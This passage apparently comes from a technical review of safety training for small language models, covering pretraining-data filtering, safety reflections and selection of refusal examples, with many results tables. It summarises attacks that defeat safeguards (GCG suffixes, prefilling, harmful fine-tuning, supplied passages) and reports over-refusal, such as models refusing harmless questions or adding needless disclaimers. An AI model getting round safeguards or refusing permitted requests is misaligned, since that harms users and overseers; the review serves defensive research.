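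Real classifiers also tend to miss the same documents. The next table compares the recall that Maini and colleagues measured with the recall expected if the classifiers' errors were independent. Both treat GPT-4o-mini's scores as the correct answers.

| Harmful means a score of | Qwen2.5-7B | Embedding model | Higher of the two | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 89.4% | 77.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
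| 3 or more | 52.3% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 84.8% |

At the stricter threshold, the pair missed about a quarter of the documents. Most of those probably still received a 1 or 2, which was enough for them to be rewritten. Older tools did far worse. A profanity checker found 3.1% of the documents with a score of 1 or more and 9.3% of those with a score of 3 or more. Llama Guard found 10.4% and 26.5%, though it was designed to judge conversations, not web pages.

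Running a large classifier over a small model's training text can take more computation than training the model. By a common approximation, a model uses two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. Running a 7-billion-parameter model over 600 billion tokens would then take about 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 6.1 × 10²¹. The embedding model would need about 3% as much computation as the training. A team with a small budget could use an embedding classifier alone, or start from the published SafeLM datasets.

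### When to introduce the new text

SafeLM's training included the rewritten text and refusals from the beginning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a later start would work better. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Training began with only safe text, and the team added the rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. A fourth model, labeled 100%, trained only on safe text. The team ran the experiment with and without the harmfulness tag.

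The best starting point depended on the method for choosing tokens. Ordinary sampling here means picking each token at random from the ten most probable, with more probable tokens picked more often.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After SFT | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | about 20% | 0% |
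| Attack with an optimised suffix | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. GCG, the attack in the last row, searches for a string of odd-looking tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply.

Sam and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. A model may benefit from learning basic language and facts before it is trained on safety text, because otherwise it may learn only shallow rules. SafeBeam, however, depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful content, and longer exposure strengthens that link. A further test supports the second explanation. Linear classifiers trained to separate harmful from safe text using the models' internal activations worked best for models trained with the tag from the start.

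An earlier start also means more safety text in total, so timing and quantity change together. If only quantity mattered, the earliest start should always have been the safest, but with ordinary sampling it was not. The difference between starting at 20% and at 60% may not be reliable, because the error bands for ordinary sampling come from five sets of answers and give little indication of how much two pretraining runs with the same recipe would differ. The poor result for safe-only text is more convincing because it appeared in both studies.

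Over-refusal changed little. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 0% or 20% complied slightly more often with everyday requests. With SafeBeam, they refused somewhat more often, but a larger share of the answers they gave were helpful.

Starting early did not visibly harm general ability either. The study used seven tests, and the last column shows the average of the five that are not about trivia or mathematics.

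| Start | All seven tests | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 48.2% |
| 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 47.5% |
| 100% (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 48.4% |

The advantage of an early start comes entirely from trivia and mathematics. The trivia result could arise because deleting flagged documents removes facts that rewriting preserves. However, in the earlier SafeLM experiments, trivia scores were almost the same for raw text (35.2%) and safe-only text (34.6%). Sam and colleagues instead credit the quality of the synthetic text, which could also explain the mathematics result.

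For most small models, the results with ordinary sampling matter more than those with SafeBeam, because common software for running models locally does not include SafeBeam. On this evidence, a developer could begin with safe text and add the rest after about a fifth of training.

### Refusing to help and not knowing how

The poor results for safe-only text seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which found that deleting text about a dangerous subject protected models unusually well. The subject was specialised biology that could be relevant to biological weapons. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

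Their filter had two stages. The first checked each training document for key terms that a large language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.6% of the pretraining documents, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier examined the rest so that harmless biology documents could be kept. Because so few documents reached it, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The team also tried a stronger version that skipped the classifier and deleted every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the total.

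Models trained on the filtered text did about as well as chance on questions about the filtered subject when they had to rate each possible answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject when the team fine-tuned them on the kind of biology text it had filtered out, using up to 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. Earlier defences, applied after pretraining, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful subject.

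The SafeLM experiments and *Deep Ignorance* differ in what the researchers deleted and what they measured:

| | SafeLM, safest text only | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Every document with a harm score of 1 or more, including mild swearing | Documents about one specialised subject |
| Measured | Whether the model answers harmful requests of many kinds | Whether the model knows facts about that subject |
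| Fine-tuning before the test | Mathematics problems | Text on the deleted subject, or Wikipedia |
| Result | ASR rose from 38.8% to 43.8% | Knowledge fell to about chance on one of two tests and resisted relearning |

The results are compatible, because a filtered model could be both more willing to help with harm and less able to do so. Sam and colleagues describe their safe-only model as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but that filter covered only one subject and did not remove insults, fraud or violence from the text.

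Deleting documents about a harm helps more when the harm requires technical knowledge that appears in few documents. If the model never learns that knowledge, a jailbreak can extract little. Deletion helps less with an act such as reading a neighbour's post, because a model could suggest ways to do it from general knowledge about letterboxes. Removing every page about stolen post would hardly reduce the model's ability to help, and would also remove text that presents the act as wrong.

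ASR does not separate these cases well. A judge might count a confident but wrong answer to a biology question as harmful, while a knowledge test does not measure whether the model would have refused. To compare deletion and rewriting fairly, a developer would need ASR and knowledge test scores for the same models, plus a measure of how useful the harmful answers are, such as the StrongREJECT score.

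Deletion has two further limits that matter on a user's device. First, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the request. When O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer, they did well on questions they could not otherwise answer. A small model that can search the web or read documents would have the same weakness. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The second limit is the size of the models. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier proof of concept with models of up to 500 million parameters, but it used no more than 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

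They also had a model rewrite the biology documents with errors, to replace the missing knowledge with false information. This approach did not improve on filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the knowledge tests. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

There is also an argument for leaving some harmful text in. Sam and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard, as finding that removing all harmful text can leave a model with a poor understanding of harm and more inclined to comply with harmful requests. A model that has seen toxic text may represent toxicity more distinctly, which later safety training can use. This would fit the SafeLM results. The argument does not extend to specialised knowledge about weapons, because a model can recognise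 a harmful request without it.

### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even a perfect filter may not be enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University demonstrated this in MedSafetyWorld, an artificial world of invented drugs that have good and bad health effects. Saying that a drug causes heart failure counts as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure counts as harmful.

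They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world, then gave them supervised fine-tuning that included refusals. They then tested two attacks on the models. The first, prefilling, writes the opening of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The second fine-tunes the model on harmless questions.

| Pretraining text | ASR with prefilling | ASR after harmless fine-tuning |
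|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every mention of a bad effect deleted | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful statements deleted, safety reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The first model's training text had no sentences that started from a bad effect and named a drug that causes it. The model could still go from a bad effect to a drug, because it had learned from side-effect warnings which drugs cause which bad effects, and from harmless examples how to work backwards from an effect to a drug. Deleting every mention of a bad effect prevented this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

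Rewriting did worse than deletion here, the opposite of the SafeLM result. This is probably because the rewritten sentences still link the drug to its effect, adding only that the effect is dangerous, and in this world that link is all a person needs to know to do harm. The rewriting also used fixed templates and lacked SafeLM's long explanations. Together with *Deep Ignorance*, the result suggests deleting text when the facts themselves are dangerous and rewriting it when the danger lies mainly in the attitude or behaviour it promotes.

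The safety reflections in the last row are Li and colleagues' own method. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to 100 words, ending at a full stop where possible. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a guard model with 600 million parameters, labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The team inserts the label after the segment and follows each unsafe label with the token that ends a text, so the model learns to stop there. They label the answers used in SFT the same way and add a label for the request at the start. The trained model writes these labels as it answers and can stop partway through a harmful answer.

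SafeLM's tag appears only in harmful text and at random positions, so it sometimes comes before the harmful passage it is supposed to mark. Reflections appear in safe text too, and each reflection is a judgement of the segment just before it. The model is therefore trained to make these judgements throughout pretraining and can generate them with ordinary sampling.

Li and colleagues tested the method on real text by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. The figures below are attack success rates (ASR) on harmful requests from AdvBench and DirectHarm4, with adversarial GCG suffixes added.

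| Reflections added in | Prefilling | GCG on AdvBench | GCG on DirectHarm4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% | 22.4% |
| SFT only | 17.7% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from including reflections in the SFT data, so developers who cannot pretrain can still get most of it. Adding reflections to the pretraining data as well removes between 41% and 79% of the remaining successful attacks. Adding them only to the pretraining data doesn't help, because the later SFT data contains none and so doesn't train the model to keep writing them.

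The reflections did little harm to the model's usefulness. The model with reflections gave helpful answers to 96.0% of everyday requests, compared with 93.7% for the standard model. It scored 46.8% on tests of general knowledge, against 47.6% for the standard model, and did slightly better on IFEval. Less frequent reflections took less compute but were less effective against prefilling. In a test with a 360-million-parameter model, prefilling succeeded 21.2% of the time with segments of up to 100 words and 39.4% with segments of up to 300.

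The team also trained versions with 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters, and using reflections in both stages gave the lowest ASR at every size. Among models that saw reflections only in SFT, the larger ones were much better at recognising harmful text. Models that had also seen reflections in pretraining did better than these at every size. Larger models seem to need fewer examples to learn to recognise harmful text, so the smallest models have the most to gain from pretraining data. This is some of the more direct evidence for the capacity hypothesis, that training data matters more for models with less capacity, though it concerns recognising harm rather than refusing.

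The method is weak against fine-tuning by people outside the developer's control. Li and colleagues first assumed that a company hosts the model, mixes 30 of its own SFT examples into any customer's fine-tuning data, and adjusts the chat template so that every answer starts with a reflection. Under those conditions, ASR was 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without these measures, it was 20.8% after mathematics and 79.5% after harmful answers. A developer can't enforce these measures on a model that people download and run on their own devices. Reflections can protect such a model against hostile prompts, but they offer little protection against users who retrain it.

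### What developers report filtering

Developers of widely used models disclose much less than these researchers do. O'Brien and colleagues list several companies that mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data, but found that none gives precise details of what it filtered, how much it removed or how it checked the result. One of these companies is Google, which mentions filtering in its report on Gemma 3, a family of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Nobody outside Google can therefore tell how much of the small Gemma 3 models' behaviour is due to filtering.

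Beam, from the American company Reflection, is far too large to count as a small model, with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are used for any one token. According to its report, the company removed duplicate and near-duplicate text to reduce memorisation, and filtered out sensitive personal information and sexual and other "not safe for work" content. It plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm in future models. The report's description of the safety filtering does not include error rates or the share of text removed.

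## Selecting a small set of safety examples from a large one

Developers who build on someone else's base model cannot change its pretraining text, but they can choose the examples for SFT and DPO. Public collections contain far more safety examples than a model seems to need. Training on all of them wastes computing time, and too many refusals in the training data make a model refuse harmless requests as well. Developers therefore have to decide how many examples to use and which ones.

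### How many refusals are enough?

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general ones from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They picked harmful questions at random from a collection of people's attempts to make a chatbot misbehave. GPT-3.5 turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe answer, usually a refusal. The team then fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion.

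Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 100 examples made its answers less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. Scores on three general tests changed by less than one percentage point. But with 2,000 examples, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless XSTest questions as harmful. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests like these.

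The wording of the safety examples mattered as well as their number. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A small set therefore needs both varied phrasing and varied harms.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe on newer models with 1,000 refusals and 20,000 Alpaca examples. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests, while the small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused between 75% and 90%. Over-refusal on borderline requests rose above 20%, so the small model had a similar drawback but gained less protection.

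One proposed explanation is that when a model learns to refuse request x, the probability that it refuses another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K(x′, x), which measures how much a parameter update made for one request also changes the answer to the other. Harmful requests are similar to one another by this measure, which would explain why a few hundred refusals protect against thousands of other requests. But XSTest's harmless questions are also similar to harmful ones, and the similarity hardly changed during training. If this explanation is right, training on more refusals will not teach a model to tell the two apart. Even for ordinary requests, the refusal probability of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

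Adding more examples does not make up for badly written ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that the same style of answer caused the least over-refusal with 256 safety examples as with 2,048.

### Random choice, categories and quality scores

Choosing examples at random is easy, but the sample has the same imbalances as its source. If 0.1% of the examples in a collection concern a particular harm, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of them.

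Balancing by category reduces this risk. For the last step of building STAR-1, Wang, Tu and colleagues calculated a discard value for each of the 2,368 remaining examples:

discard value = (share of examples from the same source) × (share in the same harm category)

Each example's value is its source's share of the set multiplied by its category's share, or zero if either share is below average. The team repeatedly removed the example with the highest value until 1,000 were left. An example whose source supplies 30% of the set and whose category makes up 25% has a value of 0.075. An example from the same source in a category with a below-average share of 5% has a value of zero, so it stays.

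Balancing the categories takes almost no computing power once every example has a category, which GPT-4o assigned here. But the method treats all examples in a category as interchangeable. A hundred versions of the same fraud request would fill the fraud quota, so the developer has to remove near-duplicates first. The team did this but did not test balancing separately, so its contribution is unknown.

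They tested the quality scores by comparing 1,000 examples that got top marks from GPT-4o with 1,000 that averaged 7.7 out of 10, and with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 reasoning traces about safety. The table gives the average share of safe answers on four tests for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Safety data | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
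| SafeChain, 1,000 at random | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with middling scores | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 with top scores | 90.3% | 93.3% |

For the small model, 40 times as much SafeChain data added 5.2 points. Replacing middling STAR-1 examples with top-scoring ones added 14.3 points without increasing the number of examples. Some of that gain may come from balancing, since the team describes balancing only the top-scoring set.

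This method takes a lot of computation because it scores finished answers, and STAR-1 needed about 41,000 of them to yield 1,000 examples. Another weakness is that the team kept only clearly harmful requests. They set aside those that GPT-4o could not place in a harm category, including those on which people might disagree. Models trained on the result refused many of XSTest's harmless questions. Two of them (apparently those with 7 and 8 billion parameters) had an average over-refusal rate of 31.1%, with partial refusals counted as half. Adding harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones (up to 915) lowered this rate to 21.9%, but it also lowered the share of safe answers on the safety tests from 94.0% to 90.3%.

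### Choosing by what happens inside the model

A developer can also use a model's internal activations to find the examples the model most needs. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether a reasoning model was about to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose to a plateau as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply just before the answer began. Each example's selection score is the size of this change. If the plateau averages 0.8 and the final value is 0.2, the example scores 0.6.

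Training on the highest-scoring 1.7% of the safety data gave results comparable to training on all of it. To calculate the scores, the developer must run the model on every candidate until it finishes reasoning. The scores apply only to that model, and the method needs a reasoning model that shows the drop. The method also doesn't check for variety, so it could select many examples of the same weakness. The experiments used models with at least 7 billion parameters.

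For preference pairs, there is direct evidence from small models. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, selected pairs from five datasets with about 259,000 in total, including PKU-SafeRLHF. Their method represents each pair by the difference between the model's average internal activations for the two answers:

z = h(request, preferred answer) − h(request, rejected answer)

Two pairs whose differences point the same way probably teach much the same thing. The selection works as follows:

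1. Calculate z for every pair.
2. Find the 50 main directions of variation in the largest dataset, then add directions that occur only in the other datasets.
3. Describe each pair by how strongly it varies along these directions. Its strength q is the length of this description.
4. Add one pair at a time, favouring strong pairs that differ from those already chosen.

Step 4 uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities. For two pairs with strengths q₁ and q₂ and similarity K, where 1 means identical, the determinant is

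q₁² × q₂² × (1 − K²)

If both strengths are 1, the determinant is about 0.02 for two nearly identical pairs (K = 0.99) and 0.99 for two very different ones (K = 0.1). With more pairs, the determinant also shrinks towards zero when any pair repeats what the others contain.

The next table gives the average ASR on four tests after DPO on 10,000 or 30,000 selected pairs. K-means groups examples by similarity and samples from the groups. DEITA uses a 13-billion-parameter model to rate quality and complexity.

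| Selection rule | Gemma-3-1B, 10,000 | Gemma-3-1B, 30,000 | Llama-3.2-3B, 10,000 | Llama-3.2-3B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.1% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 18.9% |
| DEITA | 32.4% | 32.4% | 19.7% | 17.1% |
| K-means | 28.7% | 25.2% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| DOG-DPO, strength only | 27.3% | 23.1% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| DOG-DPO, strength and variety | 23.5% | 22.8% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

Before DPO, the averages were 38.5% for Gemma and 25.4% for Llama. Training on all 259,000 pairs lowered them to 25.6% and 2.3%. Training on only the 30,000 selected pairs, 11.6% of the total, gave a better result than the full data for one model and a slightly worse one for the other.

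Selecting for variety helped smaller sets most. It lowered ASR by 4 to 5 points with 10,000 pairs but by only about half a point with 30,000, presumably because a larger set covers most directions anyway. Simply taking the strongest pairs gave an ASR of 25.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 10.5% for the full method. DEITA was hardly better than random choice, perhaps because its ratings of general quality and complexity have little to do with safety. GPT-4o's scores for STAR-1, by contrast, measured safety directly.

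Llama became safer while still answering most harmless prompts. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 12.8% to 15.7%, compared with 16.0% for random pairs and 16.3% for all pairs. MMLU scores changed by about a tenth of a point or less. On four data-centre graphics processors, selection and training together took about one hour for Gemma and two for Llama, compared with 6.5 and 12.9 hours for training on all pairs. Calculating the activations took nearly all the selection time.

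Selecting for variety can favour mislabelled pairs, because they differ from correctly labelled ones. Zhang and colleagues give less weight to unusual pairs in the smaller datasets but not in the largest, so a noisy collection such as BeaverTails would need cleaning before selection.

### Less is Safer

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built Less is Safer, a dataset of 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests selected from TRIDENT-Edge, a set of 19,000 machine-written harmful requests with safe answers. The other half are newly generated borderline requests with helpful answers.

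#### Scoring the features

The selection uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or copyright law. The team used an existing autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B with about 130,000 features, and counted a feature as active in a request if it was active at any token.

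To find the features related to safety, they compared how often each one was active in safety data and in Alpaca's general instructions. If p is the share of requests in which a feature is active, then

score = ln[p(safety) / (1 − p(safety))] − ln[p(general) / (1 − p(general))]

They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Two invented features illustrate the effect:

| Active in safety requests | Active in general requests | Plain difference | Score |
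|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.9 points | −3.89 − (−6.91) ≈ 3.0 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 0 − (−0.41) ≈ 0.4 |

A plain difference would rank the common feature higher, although it may be just a frequent sentence structure. The score ranks the rare feature far higher because it is 20 times as frequent in safety requests.

The formula has less influence on the final dataset than this example suggests. The team kept every feature with a positive score, and a score is positive whenever the feature is more common in safety data, so a plain difference would have kept the same features. The team used the size of the score only to break ties between requests.

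Keeping every feature above zero also lets in irrelevant ones. For example, it keeps a feature for academic roles because harmful requests often come from someone claiming to be a researcher. As a check, a language model read descriptions of the features and marked 11,470 as related to safety. The 1,200 selected requests covered 91.7% of these, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size.

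#### Covering the most features per word

The selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the request with the highest value of

number of safety features not yet covered / number of words

Without the division, long requests would rank higher just because they activate more features. A 17-word request for legal loopholes that would let someone escape justice for corporate fraud, which touches on several harms at once, ranked eighth. A 212-word request about an algorithm to justify violent protests ranked 18,773rd because it mostly repeated one idea and added background.

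The team tested the rule by choosing 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core, a related set of 26,000. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had learned from Alpaca to follow instructions but had no safety training. The table shows unsafe answers averaged over S-Eval and SALAD-Bench, two tests that include both plain requests and jailbreaks.

| Selection rule | Plain requests | Jailbreaks |
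|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.8% | 22.0% |
| Fewest features covered | 4.5% | 24.1% |
| K-means | 5.1% | 21.1% |
| Most new features | 6.8% | 14.3% |
| Most new features per word | 4.3% | 13.7% |

Covering more features helped a great deal against jailbreaks but made little difference on plain requests, where deliberately covering as few features as possible worked almost as well as the full method. Counting features without dividing by length gave the worst results on plain requests, which fits the team's concern that this rule would select mostly long jailbreaks.

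These results do not include over-refusal, so the selected examples might have made the model more cautious in general. The team also chose training settings that made differences between datasets easy to see, with a learning rate one-tenth of that in their main experiment. The rule took 10.7 milliseconds per request on one graphics processor, while k-means took 15.5 milliseconds with an embedding model of 8 billion parameters.

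#### Generating the borderline half

The borderline half began with 1,200 seeds the team selected from OR-Bench. Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote each seed to make it look riskier, and the guard model Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B labelled the result. If the guard model labelled it safe, Gemini rewrote it again. If the label was unsafe or controversial, Gemini judged whether the request was actually harmful. Harmful requests went back for revision, and those that only looked harmful entered the dataset.

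One seed was about writing a strongly worded message to a public figure. The judge rejected the first rewrite, a question about how to track an official's private schedule, as stalking. It accepted the second, a question about how to follow the official's public appearances to voice disapproval at them. Gemini then wrote an answer that suggested official websites and local news and included a warning about harassment.

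A professional annotator checked 200 of the requests and approved 91%. If that rate holds for all 1,200, about 100 are either truly harmful or too obviously harmless to be useful.

The training answers also affect the model's style. In the borderline half, 65.2% of answers end with a sentence such as "I hope this helps", and the trained model ended 20% of its safe answers to S-Eval's jailbreaks the same way. It evidently carried the pattern over from borderline requests to harmful ones. The pattern is sometimes a nuisance. For example, when asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game, the model gave some advice, then added that it could not explain how to destroy a real one. The over-refusal test counted this as a normal answer.

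#### Comparison with larger datasets

The main experiment used the same Llama model and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The columns give average unsafe answers on six sets of harmful requests and average over-refusal on five sets of borderline ones. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2SA / (S + A)

where S is 100% minus the unsafe rate and A is 100% minus the over-refusal rate.

| Training data | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: F1 | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: F1 |
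|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer (2,400) | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 | 9.7% | 15.9% | 87.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge (19,000) | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 | 2.8% | 40.3% | 74.0 |
| TRIDENT-Core (26,000) | 2.5% | 50.7% | 65.5 | 3.9% | 37.4% | 75.8 |
| WildJailbreak, random (2,400) | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.5 | 10.2% | 33.2% | 76.6 |
| WildJailbreak (262,000) | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 | 10.1% | 28.5% | 79.7 |

Less is Safer has the highest F1 on both models, with less than 1% as many examples as WildJailbreak. Its advantage over the TRIDENT sets comes entirely from less over-refusal, and its models give more unsafe answers than TRIDENT's. F1 weights over-refusals and unsafe answers equally, so a developer who cares mainly about blocking harmful requests might still prefer TRIDENT.

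On Llama, Less is Safer's lead over WildJailbreak depends on one of the five over-refusal tests, FalseReject, whose method inspired the generated half of the Less is Safer dataset. Without that test, F1 is 79.5 for Less is Safer and 82.4 for WildJailbreak. On XSTest alone, the Llama model trained on Less is Safer refused 34.8% of harmless questions, compared with 6.4% for the one trained on WildJailbreak. On Qwen, Less is Safer still leads without FalseReject, by 86.1 to 83.8. The team also tuned the shared training settings on sets of about 2,400 examples, which may have put the larger datasets at a disadvantage.

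#### Where the improvement comes from

Training on each half alone, with 2,400 examples each time, shows the effect of each half more clearly. The first row of the next table is for a random sample from TRIDENT-Edge, the source of the selected half.

| 2,400 training examples | Unsafe | Over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, random | 2.3% | 52.0% | 64.3 |
| Harmful requests, selected by features | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.3 |
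| Generated borderline requests | 27.4% | 18.1% | 77.0 |
| Half selected, half generated | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |

With these stronger training settings, a model trained on harmful requests selected by their features was hardly safer than one trained on randomly chosen ones, and it over-refused slightly more. Most of the improvement in F1 must therefore come from adding the borderline half. Li, Yu and colleagues did not test combining random harmful requests with the generated borderline ones, which would avoid the work of selecting by features.

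Features may be more useful for choosing the borderline seeds. When the team replaced the scored features with ones a language model had marked as safety-related, unsafe answers barely changed, but Llama's over-refusal rose from 27.7% to 39.1%. Qwen's rose only from 15.9% to 18.8%. Some of this could be chance, since retraining the autoencoder on safety text, which was meant to improve it, lowered Llama's F1 from 82.3 to 79.4 and raised Qwen's from 87.1 to 88.0.

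Training on the dataset took about one hour of processor time for the 8-billion-parameter model. The training had a modest effect on general ability. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 66.9% and the school mathematics score fell from 85.7% to 83.8%.

#### Where the gains level off

Before choosing the size of the dataset, the team trained the Llama model on different numbers of harmful requests from TRIDENT-Edge and no borderline requests. They tested it on 2,000 other requests from TRIDENT-Edge and 500 generated borderline requests.

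| Harmful requests in training | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,600 | 0.70% | 12.4% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

Going from 600 to 1,000 examples cut the number of unsafe answers from 55 to 20. Another 800 examples cut it only to 14, a difference that could be due to chance. The result agrees with the range of 500 to 1,000 examples in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, although the data and models are different.

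The test requests came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the table shows how many examples a model needs to learn to refuse familiar kinds of request. Unfamiliar jailbreaks could need more examples, or more varied ones. Over-refusal stayed almost flat here, unlike in the earlier study, but it was already above 11% with 600 examples. Adding 1,200 borderline requests to 1,200 harmful ones lowered over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%.

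### What is known below 5 billion parameters

Nobody has reported a table like this one for a small model. Bianchi and colleagues said they did not know whether the necessary number of examples changes with model size, and the smallest model trained on the Less is Safer data has 8 billion parameters. For small models, the figure of about 1,000 harmful examples and the value of the generated borderline half are therefore both extrapolations, though nothing in the method limits the borderline half to large models. Examples chosen with Llama's features also worked on Qwen, so a developer could use them without an autoencoder for their own model.

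The direct evidence comes from a few experiments with different aims. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen refusals left Qwen2.5-1.5B less safe than larger models, whereas training on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning traces brought a reasoning model of the same size to 90.3% safe answers. The two experiments used different tests, so their results are not directly comparable. In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) also report safer small models with as little as one-eleventh of the data that human-supervised methods used. However, they generated examples to suit each model instead of selecting them from a collection.

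DPO seems to need more examples. With *DOG-DPO*'s full method, training on 10,000 pairs gave both small models most of the benefit of training on 30,000, but the study didn't test smaller sets. Both models' developers had already safety-trained them, so a base model might need more pairs.

These experiments also allow a first test of the idea that small models depend more on well-chosen data. In the STAR-1 comparison, training on top-scoring examples instead of middling ones cut unsafe answers by about 60% at both model sizes, from 24.0% to 9.7% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 16.1% to 6.7% at 7 billion. The smaller model improved by more percentage points (14.3 against 9.4), as the idea predicts, but it also had more unsafe answers to remove.

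In the preference experiments, by contrast, selection helped the larger model more. With 10,000 pairs, *DOG-DPO*'s selection lowered ASR by 27% relative to random choice for Gemma-3-1B and by 77% for Llama-3.2-3B. The two models come from different companies and started with different levels of safety, so size may not explain the difference. Neither comparison clearly supports the idea that selection matters more as models get smaller.

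A developer can settle the question for a particular model by training it on sets of different sizes. A 1-billion-parameter model could be trained on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 harmful requests, each with and without an equal number of borderline ones. These runs should take only a few hours in total, since training an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,400 examples took about an hour of processor time. Training on random samples of the same sizes would show whether a more elaborate selection rule is worth using.

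## Writing the answers to harmful requests

A harmful request in the training data can have many safe answers. These answers affect the trained model differently, especially how often it refuses harmless requests.

Most answers in safety datasets contain a refusal statement ("I can't help with that") and a rationale, which gives the reason for refusing. The table shows the main forms an answer can take when someone asks how to open a neighbour's letterbox and read her post without her noticing.

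| Form | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| Statement only | I can't help with that. |
| Statement first | I can't help with that. Reading your neighbour's post invades her privacy and is illegal in many countries. |
| Statement last | Reading your neighbour's post invades her privacy and is illegal in many countries. I can't help with that. |
| Generic rationale | This kind of behaviour invades people's privacy and is illegal in many countries. |
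| Request-specific rationale | Opening your neighbour's letterbox to read her post invades her privacy and is illegal in many countries. |
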